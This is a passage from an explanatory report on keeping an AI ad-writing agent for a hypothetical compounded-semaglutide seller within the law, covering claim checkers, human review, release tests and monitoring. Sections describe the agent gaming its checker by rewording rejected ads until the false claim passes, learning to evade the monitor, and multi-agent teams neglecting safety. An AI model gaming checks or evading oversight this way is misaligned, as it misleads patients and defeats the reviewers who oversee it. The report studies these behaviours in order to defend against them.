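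Quillmere could also change what the agent tries to maximize, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each unsupported claim. In the courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues, penalties cut misaligned tactics by more than half, though false information was harder to remove than pressure on the judge.

The right penalty is hard to set. In Quillmere's first round, the Wegovy ad brought in 35 sign-ups from 5,000 viewers and the careful ad 20. If a sign-up is worth $100, the Wegovy ad earns an extra $1,500. A checker that notices the claim 90% of the time would have to deduct about $1,670 to cancel this. But if the agent then shows the ad to 50,000 people, the extra income is $15,000, and the same deduction cancels only about a tenth of it. The penalty has to grow with the audience, or Quillmere has to block the ad outright.

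Another option is to count refunds and complaints against an ad. This doesn't require judging whether the ad is true, but it works mainly for problems that customers notice, such as a monthly price that turns out to exclude the drug. Even then, if nobody who signs up through the careful ad asks for a refund, 43% of those who sign up through the Wegovy ad would have to ask for one before the two ads did equally well.

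### A claims library

A claims library is a list of approved statements, each stored with its evidence and any qualification it needs. The agent has to build its ads from this list instead of writing its own claims. One entry for Quillmere might be "Compounded semaglutide, $249 a month including medication," stored with the current price schedule, the pharmacy's name, the required notice that the FDA hasn't reviewed the drug, and the entry's expiration date.

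The library makes checking much easier, because software only has to compare the ad with the approved claims. An invented average would fail the check because it isn't among them. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) tested this type of comparison on AI-written claims about brain tumor scans. The researchers put each claim into a structured form linked to the patient's data, then planted errors such as the wrong tumor region or probability. Their software identified exactly the planted errors in all 6,620 claims. This result applies only to claims already in that form. A language model that converts ordinary sentences into structured claims can still misread them.

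*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports a test of whether models could back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from a source. The quotations usually supported at least part of the claim, but less often all of it. In one type of failure, the "unsupported addition," the quotation supports some of the claim and the model has added the rest. Quillmere would face the same problem if it let the agent paraphrase. For example, the library might contain "compounded semaglutide" and the agent might write "compounded semaglutide, for the same results." Requiring the exact approved wording avoids this.

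The library takes staff time, because somebody has to write the entries and keep them current. It probably also loses some sales, because the agent has fewer messages to test, although the agent can still vary the order, layout and audience. The library also spreads any mistake its reviewers make. If one of them approves "same active ingredient as Wegovy," the agent will probably find that the phrase sells and put it in most of the ads.

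A library of statements isn't enough if the agent can still generate its own pictures. The only claim the FDA identified in its letter to VIV RX was the company's name on the pictured vials. The FDA suggested that the company respond by naming the firms that actually make its products and sending samples of their labels. Quillmere could collect those names and samples before it approves its first image.

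### How often automated checkers are wrong

If the agent writes freely, software has to split each ad into claims, find the evidence for each one and decide whether that evidence is good enough. A second language model usually does this. It takes seconds and costs little, but it makes a lot of mistakes. The available measurements of its error rate come from related tasks, not American drug ads.

Hobbs and Hinson tested their system on 29,320 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document. The system questions three models from different providers and combines their answers. It caught 77% of the unsupported claims and passed 82% of the supported ones, about as good as the best published results on this benchmark. Their company sells the system, but they released its answer to every claim so that others can check the score. Two of the three models, which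 are fast and cheap, passed more of the supported claims when used alone but caught only two-thirds of the unsupported ones.

The checkers did worst on text that was mostly right. One part of the benchmark consists of news summaries, which are often accurate except for a single detail. One of the fast models caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the full system caught 33. An otherwise accurate ad with one false number would pose the same difficulty.

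*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three open models on about 2,000 scientific claims. The models judged whether the evidence supported each claim, contradicted it or was insufficient. They recognized between 27% and 80% of the contradicted claims. An advertiser should reject both contradicted and unproven claims, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. If only "supported" counts as a pass, the best model, Qwen3, would have let through about 3% of the claims it should have stopped, and the worst, Mistral, about 20%. Qwen3 would also have rejected at least a third of the claims that the evidence supported.

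*A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Capital One to check marketing emails against written rules. The system first picks out which of 460 requirements might apply to an email, then checks the email against each of those. The first step found 89% of the relevant requirements. In the second, the best model found 74% of the violations, and its overall accuracy of 66.5% implies that it passed only about 59% of the compliant emails. If the two steps fail independently, the whole process finds about two-thirds of violations. The researchers tested very small models on synthetic emails, and they intend the tool for use under human supervision.

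Stronger models do better. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find rule violations in simulated customer-service conversations. The test was deliberately hard, favoring violations that another AI judge had missed. In the healthcare conversations, GPT-5 caught 78% of the violations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 90% and Gemini 3 Pro caught 95%. But no model judged every turn correctly in more than 57% of those conversations. Errors also add up in ads, on a smaller scale, because one ad can make several claims. Quillmere's headline about members losing 23% made six, and a checker that is right about each claim 95% of the time would get all six right only 74% of the time.

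*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on images generated from 126 rulings by the UK's advertising regulator. The models caught between 37% and 97% of the violations. The best of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored only 70 out of 100 on a measure that also counts false alarms. Breaking each rule into simple questions about objects, text and positions in the image improved performance. GPT-5.4 mini went from catching 37% of the violations to 80%. *EVADE-Bench* (2025) contains 442 texts and 1,203 images from real weight-loss advertising in Chinese online stores. It describes the images as especially hard because they mix written claims with visual cues.

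| Test | What the checker judged | Bad items caught | Good items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson, full system | Claims against a document | 77% | 82% |
| Hobbs and Hinson, fast models alone | The same claims | 66% to 67% | 88% to 89% |
| *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Qwen3 | Scientific claims against evidence | About 97% | At most 66% |
| Purpura and colleagues, best model | Marketing emails against one requirement | 74% | About 59% |
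| Yang and colleagues, three leading models | Healthcare conversations against rules | 78% to 95% | 87% to 93%, also naming the right rule |
| Kim and colleagues, eight models | Images against advertising rules | 37% to 97% | Not given separately |

Most of these checkers test whether a statement agrees with a document or breaks a rule. "Same active ingredient as Wegovy" agrees with the pharmacy's records, so even an accurate checker would tend to pass it. To catch the problem, Quillmere also has to give the checker the implied claims, such as "this drug is as effective as Wegovy," and ask for evidence of them.

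The choice of checker also affects which claims get flagged. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both.

Disagreement between checkers can help find errors, however. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks AI answers about heart disease. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted and found five wrong. Among accepted claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Quillmere could run two checkers and have a person review every ad on which they disagree. The five errors were small, such as a recommendation one grade stronger than the guideline's, but a change that small in a drug ad could make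 the claim unlawful.

### Ten thousand ads and one checker

Suppose Quillmere's agent writes 10,000 ad variants, of which 300 are unlawful. An automated checker catches 90% of the unlawful ads and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. It stops 270 unlawful ads and releases 30, but it also flags 485 of the 9,700 lawful ads. Only 36% of the 755 flagged ads are unlawful, and a person who spends four minutes on each would need about 50 hours to read them.

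Those rates are better than some measured rates. The next table applies Hobbs and Hinson's results to the same 10,000 ads, assuming that results for single claims also hold for whole ads.

| Checker | Unlawful ads caught | Unlawful ads released | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 270 | 30 | 485 |
| Hobbs and Hinson's full system | 232 | 68 | 1,756 |
| One of their fast models alone | 200 | 100 | 1,057 |

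With the full system, only 12% of the flagged ads would be unlawful. Someone who reads seven or eight harmless ads for every bad one may start approving flagged ads without much thought. Quillmere could loosen the checker to reduce false alarms, but then it would release more unlawful ads.

The 30 unlawful ads among the 9,245 released could get more than their share of the budget, because the agent will test the ads against each other and spend more on those that sell better. Most of the 30 will probably make claims that look true, since crude errors like "FDA-approved pharmacy" are the easiest to catch.

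### Rewriting until something passes

More unlawful ads get through if the agent can revise a rejected ad and submit it again. Suppose the agent keeps the unlawful claim and changes only the wording, and the checker misses 10% of such ads on each attempt. The probability that it catches the claim five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the claim gets through 41% of the time. In the example above, about 123 of the 300 unlawful ads would run instead of 30. With a checker that misses 23% per attempt, like Hobbs and Hinson's full system, 73% would get through.

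This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true. A checker that catches a claim once will often catch a close paraphrase, and some rewrites will actually fix the problem. But an agent with a record of which wordings passed will be more likely to succeed on its next try than the calculation assumes.

*R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Tencent built to rewrite rejected video ads at scale. The team trained a model to revise the ads' speech and on-screen text. The largest part of its training reward was whether Tencent's own violation detector accepted the new version. The team also had a language model compare failed rewrites with successful ones and record which phrasings worked. After training, 85.5% of the rewritten ads were compliant. Among ads that had failed for misleading exaggeration, the figure was 76%. In a three-day live test,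 advertisers adopted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those of a simpler version.

This is a sensible service for an advertiser who has used a forbidden word like "best," but it is riskier for claims that need evidence. One of the categories covers statistics, such as a claim that a course has helped 5,000 students pass an exam, and the system's reward doesn't depend on whether the figure is true. The reward is also higher for rewrites that preserve the advertiser's message. If that message is false, a high-scoring rewrite conveys the same false belief in words the detector accepts.

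Quillmere can reduce the risk by allowing one retry and then sending the ad to a person. With one retry, the 10% miss rate becomes 19%. The information in the rejection also matters. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with access to tools made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 trials. The model corrected all 33 when it received evidence that ruled the claim out, and none when the response contained no information. So "we have no records of members' weights" is probably a better reply than "rejected." The reply shouldn't identify the words that triggered the checker, because the agent could replace them and keep the claim.

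The agent also shouldn't learn to tailor its ads to the checker that decides on their release. This can happen without any training, if the agent saves the ads that passed and models new ones on them. But penalizing the agent for unsupported claims requires including some checker's verdict in its objective. Quillmere can use two checkers, one to calculate the penalty and another, whose verdicts the agent never receives, to decide on release. If the first checker keeps finding fewer unsupported claims in the agent's ads but the second doesn't, the agent has probably learned to evade the first.

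### Review by staff

Drug companies usually send promotional material to a medical, a legal and a regulatory reviewer. The medical reviewer compares the claims with the studies, the legal reviewer considers what the ad implies, and the regulatory reviewer knows what the FDA has objected to. They can also check things that software can't easily check, by phoning the pharmacy, asking to see a patient's consent form, or going through the checkout to find out whether a clinician is available.

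The main drawback is the time review takes. At five minutes per ad, checking Quillmere's 40 daily variants takes more than three hours, and checking 400 would require at least four full-time reviewers. *Prioritizing Artificial Intelligence Opportunities for Food as Health*, a review of AI in the food industry, mentions a manufacturer with five or six full-time roles just to monitor regulatory requirements by hand. It concludes that AI can help experts substantiate health claims but can't replace them, because models still hallucinate and are unreliable at judging the quality of studies.

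Human reviewers disagree with each other too. *Quality Assessment of Medical Institutions’ Websites Regarding Prescription Drug Misuse* used Japan's medical advertising guidelines to assess 87 Japanese websites that promoted GLP-1 drugs for weight loss. It found exaggerated advertising on 83% of the sites, and only one site made all five required disclosures. The reviewers' agreement averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. That is acceptable for research, but it means that the verdict on a borderline ad depends partly on who reviews it. Reviewers who agree can also both be wrong if they share a blind spot.

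### The GLP-1 claims, check by check

The table shows how each check would probably handle the claims from the enforcement cases. Cells marked (M) are based on a measurement of a similar task, and the rest are inferred from how the check works.

| Claim | Instruction | Changed objective | Claims library | Automated checker | Staff review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented average weight loss | Reduces it a little (M) | Penalty reduces it (M) | Blocks it | Usually catches it (M) | Catches it if reviewers ask for the records |
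| "FDA-approved" drug or pharmacy | Helps if it states the rule | Penalty helps if its checker knows the rule | Blocks it | Catches it if the file covers compounded drugs | Should catch it |
| "Same active ingredient as Wegovy" | Little effect, because the words may be true | Little effect | Blocks it unless someone approved the line | Probably passes it | Depends on how reviewers read the FDA's letters |
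| Fabricated photo of a patient or doctor | Helps if it covers images | Little effect unless buyers find out | Blocks it if all images come from the library | Text checker misses it, and an image checker can't confirm who the person is | Catches it if reviewers ask for proof of identity and consent |
| Seller's name on the vial | Helps if it mentions labels | Little effect | Blocks it if all images come from the library | Text checker misses it, but image checkers catch some violations (M) | Catches it if reviewers know the labeling rule |
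| Price or consultation that doesn't match the checkout | Little effect | Refunds and complaints reveal it, but late | Blocks it while the entry is current | Misses it without the current terms | Catches it if reviewers try to buy |

Only four of the 30 cells are based on measurements, none of which used GLP-1 ads. The library looks strongest partly because blocking everything unapproved is simple, but the entries in its column depend on the quality of the original approvals. The comparison with Wegovy is the hardest claim to stop because the company first has to decide not to make it. If Quillmere's lawyers think the comparison is defensible, none of these checks will block it.

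### Ads assembled from parts

Advertising platforms often accept separate headlines, images and descriptions and combine them automatically. If Quillmere supplies 10 headlines, 10 images and 5 descriptions, the platform can make 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 different ads. A reviewer who approves the 25 parts may never see most of the combinations.

Suppose one approved headline is "Compounded semaglutide from Quillmere" and one approved description, written for a page about the history of these drugs, is "In a 68-week trial, adults taking Wegovy lost an average of 15%." Each is accurate alone, but together they suggest that Quillmere's drug produced the result, and a picture of its vial would strengthen that impression. This headline and description appear together in 10 of the 500 ads, once with each image. Missing parts can also cause problems. If the notice that the FDA hasn't reviewed the drug is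 in only one of the five descriptions, 400 of the ads run without it.

Reviewing all 500 ads is tedious, and each additional image creates 50 more. Reviewing pairs takes less work. There are 100 combinations of headline and image, 50 of headline and description, and 50 of image and description, or 200 in all. This would catch the misleading pair above, but not a message that appears only when all three parts are combined. Quillmere could instead approve 20 complete ads and turn off automatic assembly where the platform allows it. It would lose some variety, but someone would have seen every ad it runs. If it keeps automatic assembly, it should at least put each required qualification in the same part as the claim it qualifies.

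### When several agents share the work

A similar problem arises when one agent writes headlines, another makes images, a third sets budgets and a fourth maintains the website. Each can do its job properly while nobody looks at the finished ad. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this type of failure in software and consulting projects.

In one project, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's with Anthropic's Mythos Preview,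 and 36 points fewer with Claude Opus 4.7. On a second project, a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse. A company therefore can't assume a model it has tested alone, or on one task, will behave as well in a team.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. That agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone. On the news project, however, this only partly closed the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

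The main reason seems to be that agents in a team left safety to each other. They were less likely than single agents to run the complete program, notice harmful results, or try to fix them. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis project, but less in the news project. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part.

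Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and none of the projects involved advertising. But the conflict between safety and cost resembles the one between accuracy and sign-ups, and the remedy is easy to copy. Quillmere could have one agent examine each complete ad alongside its landing page and checkout, and give it the power to block the ad. That agent should sit outside the normal chain of command, as its equivalent did in the consulting projects, and its objective shouldn't include sign-ups.

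### The release test

Before launch, Quillmere should test the whole process on 300 finished ads, drawn at random from those that have passed every other check. Two reviewers should separately judge each ad against the evidence file without seeing the checker's verdict. If either reviewer finds even one unlawful claim, Quillmere should halt the launch until it has found the cause.

The sample size is 300 because a clean random sample of that size is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the ads are unlawful. If the true rate were 1%, such a sample would contain no unlawful ads only about 5% of the time. *Why Didn't It Check?* uses the same calculation for a Gemma model that made no unsupported claims in 512 trials, where the true rate could still be as high as 0.58%. To show that its rate is below 0.1%, Quillmere would need about 3,000 clean ads.

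Unlawful ads can remain in the pool even when the sample is clean. The pool in the first example, with 30 unlawful ads among 9,245, would pass this test about 37% of the time. Quillmere should also have someone read every ad on which two checkers disagreed and every ad that will start with a large budget. It mustn't repeat the test on new samples until one is clean. A pool in which 1% of the ads are unlawful has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

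A second part of the test measures how often the checks miss unlawful ads. Quillmere mixes 100 ads it knows are unlawful into the queue, including several of each type in the table of GLP-1 claims. If no more than four get through, it can be reasonably confident that its checks miss fewer than 10% of ads like these. If four get through and all contain the same type of claim, that type needs its own check, even though the overall result is acceptable.

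A clinician should first approve the medical claims, and a lawyer should approve the overall impression. One named person then signs the result. That person should have the power to stop the launch, and their pay shouldn't depend on sign-ups. At Quillmere, the signer might be the head of regulatory affairs but shouldn't be the marketing manager. The signed record lists the versions of the model, the brief, the claims library and the checker, along with the sampled ads and both reviewers' verdicts. Quillmere needs a new test and a new signature if it changes the model, brief, claims library or checker, or the price or checkout process that the ads describe.

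## Testing and monitoring advertisements after release

Once ads pass the release test, the agent can show them to customers and compare the sales from each ad. These live tests publish the ads, so Quillmere can't use them to decide which claims are worth proving.

### Live tests count as advertising

The FTC's 1984 policy requires the evidence to exist before an ad "is disseminated," and has no exemption for small audiences, short runs or experiments. Section 502(bb), which covers ads for compounded drugs, has no minimum audience either.

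The FTC can choose which cases to bring, and it probably wouldn't sue over one ad that 5,000 people saw. But Quillmere's agent runs tests every day. Its first round showed the two Wegovy ads a total of 10,000 times, and two such ads a day would add up to 300,000 views in a month.

In 2025, the FDA sent Sprout Pharmaceuticals a warning letter over a single social media post by its chief executive, according to the law firm Covington. The post promoted Addyi, an approved drug for low sexual desire in women, without mentioning its risks. The FDA also objected that Sprout hadn't filed a copy of the post when it was first published, as makers of approved drugs must. Quillmere has no approved drug, so it doesn't have to file its ads, but the rule suggests that the FDA treats a post as an ad as soon as it appears.

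### Testing without real customers

Having language models play the customers is the cheapest substitute for testing ads on real people. El and Zou's simulated shoppers favored the trained model's pitches for electronics about as often as real people did, so simulations can roughly indicate which ad is more appealing. The winning ads may still contain unsupported claims, but a reviewer can remove those claims before the public sees the ads. But people deciding whether to inject a drug may behave quite differently from a model imitating them.

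Quillmere could also pay a panel of real people to look at draft ads. The FTC's policy doesn't mention panels, so a lawyer should check the design. The test seems much less like advertising if participants can't buy the drug and are told afterward which claims lacked support. The bigger problem is that purchases are rare. At the conversion rates from Quillmere's first round, a panel of 300 would produce about two sign-ups for the Wegovy ad and one for the careful ad. Quillmere would have to ask participants which ad they prefer instead, and people often misjudge what they would do with their own money.

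A copy test measures what people believe about a product after seeing an ad. FTC staff consider such tests useful for identifying implied claims, and the *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), a checklist from the law firm Venable, includes a question about whether advertisers have done this kind of testing. Quillmere could show the Wegovy ad to 200 people and the same ad without the Wegovy line to another 200, then ask both groups whether the FDA has approved the drug. If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second say yes, the line probably raised the share who believe the drug is approved by about 20 points. The second group is necessary because some people assume that any drug on sale has FDA approval.

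The same test can show whether a disclosure works. Under the staff's guidance, a disclosure isn't good enough if a significant minority of consumers still take a misleading claim from the ad. Quillmere would have trouble defending an ad that left one customer in five with a false belief about approval.

Test results also depend on who takes part. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, tested how people there read weight-loss ads. According to its *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines*, people who knew more about the drugs were more likely to think an ad was promoting them. Many participants didn't realize that weight-loss injections require a prescription. A panel drawn from the general public could therefore miss implications that Quillmere's audience would notice, or notice implications that its audience would miss.

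A copy test can show that an ad makes a claim, but not whether the claim is true. After using these methods, Quillmere can still run live tests, as long as it already has evidence for the claims in every variant. The agent would then learn which supported message sells best.

### What to log and what to read

Monitoring depends on a log with an entry for every ad that ran. Each entry should include the ad as viewers saw it, the landing page at that time, and a link to the evidence file for the ad's claims. It should also record who saw the ad, because "compounded semaglutide" may mean something different to people who searched for Wegovy. Finally, the agent should record which earlier ads it used as models for each new one. Without that record, it is hard to trace where a bad claim came from or which later ads repeated it.

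Reviewers should check ads that sell well more often than those that don't. Suppose the agent writes 2,800 ads in a week and 28 of them, or 1%, make unsupported claims. If those 28 sell well and get five times the average number of views, they account for 5% of all ad views. Reviewers who sampled ads at random would estimate a rate of about 1%, which understates how often the public sees unsupported claims.

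One solution is to draw random views from the log instead of random ads. An ad with 50,000 views is then ten times as likely to come up as one with 5,000. An ad drawn twice counts twice but needs reading only once. Reviewers should also take a separate random sample of all new ads, including those that failed, because it may show that the agent has started writing more bad claims before any of those ads are widely shown. Plotting the rate of bad claims in both samples every week shows whether the problem is in what the agent writes, what it selects, or both.

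### Noticing a rise from 1% to 3%

If the share of the agent's ads that are unlawful rises from 1% to 3%, how many ads must Quillmere read each week to notice?

The reviewers need an alarm level, a count of bad ads that would be surprising if the rate were still 1%. In a sample of 300, they would expect three bad ads at the old rate and nine at the new one, so seven is a reasonable level. The table gives the chance of reaching the alarm level in a single week, for several sample sizes.

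| Ads sampled per week | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 bad ads | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 80% |
| 500 | 10 | 3% | 93% |

If Quillmere read 300 ads a week, it would have a 96% chance of noticing the rise within two weeks and would get fewer than two false alarms a year. At five minutes per ad, this would take 25 hours a week. Reading 100 ads a week and combining the results over three weeks would take a third of the time each week, but the agent could be publishing bad ads for most of those three weeks.

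These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every bad ad they read. If they recognize only 70%, the chance that a sample of 300 triggers the alarm in a given week falls from 80% to 44%. Sampling is worthwhile only for an agent that writes many ads. At its original pace of 40 ads a day, Quillmere's agent would write 280 a week, and the reviewers could read them all.

Quillmere must take down every unlawful ad it finds, even if a sample contains only one, because the alarm level isn't a legal allowance. When the alarm goes off, software should stop the agent, block new ads and move the budget to a small set that staff have fully reviewed, until someone finds the cause. Quillmere should write this rule before launch, because a manager looking at record sales will be tempted to let the agent run another week. Only the person who signed the release test should be able to restart the agent.

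### Supervising affiliates

Affiliates' ads don't appear in the agent's log unless Quillmere requires affiliates to report them. Its contracts should limit affiliates to approved ads and make them list every website, ad account and page they use. The contracts should also require affiliates to get permission before hiring affiliates of their own and to keep copies of everything they publish. They should ban invented doctors and patients rather than rely on fine print as Medvi did. Venable's checklist for advertisers includes whether they have reviewed influencers' posts, and the ASA reports a higher risk of rule-breaking in influencer and affiliate content than in the paid ads it monitors.

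Each approved ad can carry its own tracking code, so that a sale without a recognized code earns no commission. But an affiliate could attach a valid code to an unapproved ad, so Quillmere also has to look for such ads. Meta's public ad library is a good place to start, since a search for Medvi's name there turned up thousands of ads. Staff should also search for Quillmere's web address, common misspellings, and phrases like "same as Wegovy," then compare the results with the approved list.

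These searches will miss emails, private groups, and ads that don't name the seller until after the click. Staff can join affiliates' mailing lists with ordinary-looking addresses and follow the links. They should occasionally buy the product too, because an affiliate may describe a price or consultation that customers don't get.

Withholding payment deters violations only if an affiliate expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose an affiliate runs ten unapproved ads in a month. Each earns $2,000 in commission, $500 more than an approved ad would, and Quillmere has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the affiliate forfeits only the commission on the ads Quillmere finds, it loses $2,000 on average and gains $5,000. If a single violation forfeits the whole month's $20,000, the average loss is about $13,000. Quillmere has to hold the money long enough to search for violations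 before paying it out.

### Platform review and certification

Advertising platforms screen the companies that advertise prescription drugs. Meta's *Drugs and Pharmaceuticals* requires online pharmacies and telehealth providers to be certified by LegitScript, a company that checks healthcare businesses, and then authorized by Meta. They may target only adults in countries where they are certified. Google's *Healthcare and medicines* requires advertisers to apply to promote online prescribing or drug sales. Under Google's *Prescription drug services*, some must first be accredited by LegitScript or another outside body.

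A certified business can still write an unlawful ad because certification covers the business rather than its individual ads. LegitScript's *Certified But Still Getting Disapproved?* (2026) compares certification to "the driver's license, not the road rules."

The best evidence on how well this screening works comes from an audit published in a medical journal. *Online Advertising of Compounded Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists* (Chetty, Chillakanti and colleagues, 2025) examined 79 websites selling compounded GLP-1 drugs, all found through sponsored results on Google Shopping between July and September 2024. Twenty-nine sites stated or implied that the compounded drugs had FDA approval, and seven called them generics. Thirty-two claimed benefits that aren't in the approved drugs' labeling.

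Fifty of the 79 sites displayed LegitScript certification, and 50 used "same active ingredients" or an equivalent phrase, so at least 21 did both. Only 34 sites said that their compounded drugs lacked FDA approval, so at least 16 of those displaying certification didn't say so. The published totals don't show how many of the certified sites claimed FDA approval, or whether every displayed seal was genuine.

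The audit doesn't prove that Google approved ads containing these claims. Chetty and colleagues read every page of each site, including blogs, and may have found claims that weren't in the ads.

In another audit, *Compounded glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists for weight loss*, DiStefano, Dardouri and colleagues (2024) searched in March and April 2024 for sellers with physical locations in Colorado, excluding sponsored results. They found that 41 of 93 sites (44%) referred to FDA approval when describing compounded products, compared with 37% of the sites Google was promoting. The two groups of researchers used different definitions and studied different kinds of business, so the gap is weak evidence that Google's screening helped. One Colorado seller claimed on its site that the drug was safe because "the only studies showing adverse reactions were in lab rats."

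Both audits predate the FDA's crackdown, so sellers' websites may have improved since. Platform review still had gaps in 2026. EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026) reports that large numbers of paid Medvi ads with fake doctors ran on Meta's platforms that year.

Reading ads and websites also can't reveal how a seller treats its customers. AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026) reports on a study in which a researcher posed as an eligible patient on 49 sites in late 2025. Forty-five issued a prescription, but only 13 required a video visit and three a phone call. Thirty-four charged the patient and shipped the drug without asking them to confirm the order.

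### AI surveillance by the FDA

When the FDA began its crackdown in September 2025, it admitted that its enforcement had become lax, with one warning letter to drug companies over advertising in 2023 and none in 2024. It said it was already using AI to find and review drug ads, but AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* notes that the announcement gave no further information about the tools. AgencyIQ also lists the types of promotion the FDA planned to cover, including AI-generated health content and "dark ads," which only their targets can see. Those plans would cover much of what Quillmere's agent produces, but the FDA hasn't said how many bad ads its tools find or miss.

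Lawyers at Latham & Watkins think AI could help make up for staff cuts in the FDA's drug-promotion office, although it might introduce more errors into enforcement letters. The firm's *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* describes the ads that companies file with the agency as one of its few means of surveillance. Makers of approved drugs must file these ads. The FDA doesn't receive such filings from sellers of compounded drugs, so it has to find their ads itself.

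The FDA also looks at promotions outside websites. Covington counted ten letters from the agency's drug-promotion office in the second quarter of 2026, including one to Pfizer about Facebook video ads for a lymphoma drug and another about promotional emails. All ten concerned approved drugs. The letters aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, because that would also require knowing how many problems the FDA missed.

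### Automated monitoring in the UK

The ASA's monitoring system collects ads from search engines, social media and other websites, and uses AI models to flag possible violations for staff to judge. It processed more than 60 million ads in 2025, according to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the share of the ASA's regulatory resources spent on work it starts itself, rather than in response to complaints, grew from 5% in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025.

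The ASA tested a language model on nearly 6,000 ads for alcohol and related products. The model received the relevant rules, examples from past rulings and the principles that staff apply. According to the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), the model caught about 65% of the ads with possible problems, and about 40% of the ads it flagged had one. It did better on definite rules than on matters of judgment. The ASA estimated how much the model missed by having people check a sample of the ads it hadn't flagged.

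Suppose a second checker with the same accuracy screened Quillmere's 2,800 weekly ads when 3% of them, or 84, were unlawful. It would flag about 137 ads, 55 of them correctly, and miss 29. At four minutes each, staff could review the flagged ads in about nine hours. Reading a random sample of 300 would take 25 hours and find only about nine unlawful ads. But Quillmere could learn that the 29 missed ads exist only by sampling, so it needs both the checker and the sample. A second checker that misses the same kinds of unlawful ads as the one Quillmere used before release would do worse.

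The UK results on weight-loss drugs look better. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the advertising code that the ASA enforces. CAP (2026) reports that the system captured more than 95,000 ads from 44 pharmacies and clinics between February 2025 and January 2026, of which about 35,000 concerned weight management. Around 900 ads, from 38 of the advertisers, probably broke the rules. The share of likely violations fell from 7% at the start to 4% after a formal notice to the industry in April, and to 1% after another in September.

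The timing suggests that the notices worked, although CAP had no comparison group of sellers who received no notice. The figures cover only violations that the system flagged and staff confirmed, so the true rate could be higher. They also leave out influencer and affiliate content, which worries the ASA more.

UK law makes the task easier as well. Companies there can't advertise prescription drugs to the public, so a checker can look for the word "Wegovy" or a picture of a branded pen. In the US, Quillmere may promote its drug, so the checker has to work out whether a claim is misleading and what evidence supports it. *Accuracy, potential harm, weight stigma, and commercial influence*, a study of short videos about these drugs, points out that platforms distribute the same videos in countries with very different laws without adjusting their moderation to match.

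### After finding a violation

If a reviewer finds "identical to Wegovy" in a live ad, Quillmere should withdraw the ad immediately and pause the agent. If the company waited out the FDA's usual response period of about three weeks, an agent writing 40 ads a day would produce some 600 more on working days alone. Staff should save the ad and its log entry, because they will need both to explain what happened.

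Next, staff have to find the ads that the agent derived from the original. If it wrote eight variants and two of them won the next round, there could be 16 more in the round after that. A text search for "identical to Wegovy" would miss "similar to Wegovy," but staff could find it through the record of which ad each variant came from. Some variants may have kept only the picture, and those can run again after review. Staff should also trace the claim backward, since it may have come from the landing page or a bad entry in the claims library. If affiliates received the ad, Quillmere should tell them to remove it and check that they did.

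Quillmere should also remove the whole family's sales records from the data the agent learns from, block the claim, and correct the agent's objective so that it no longer counts sign-ups from unsupported claims. If Quillmere has trained a model on the results, it may have to return to an earlier version. The agent should pass the release test again before it restarts.

If the FDA finds the violation first, Quillmere has 15 business days to explain its corrections. If it can't finish them in time, it must give the reason and say when it will. It can also send evidence that it didn't break the law. In its letter to Medica, the FDA also asked for copies of related documents. Quillmere's log would supply much of this material, including which ads carried the claim, when they ran and how the agent came to write them.

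The plan to prevent a recurrence needs to work, because the FDA keeps track of earlier warnings. In its 2025 letter to Sprout, the agency pointed out that it had warned the company in 2020 about a similar presentation of the same drug.

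## Who is liable, and which legal duties deter

Whether Quillmere pays for this kind of prevention depends partly on how much a violation would cost and who would bear that cost. US law treats the parties that help put an unlawful ad before the public differently. A seller can be liable for an ad that none of its staff has read. Agencies, toolmakers and platforms are mostly liable only if they knew, or should have known, something about the deception, and that test is hard to apply when software both writes and checks the ads.

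### The seller and its executives

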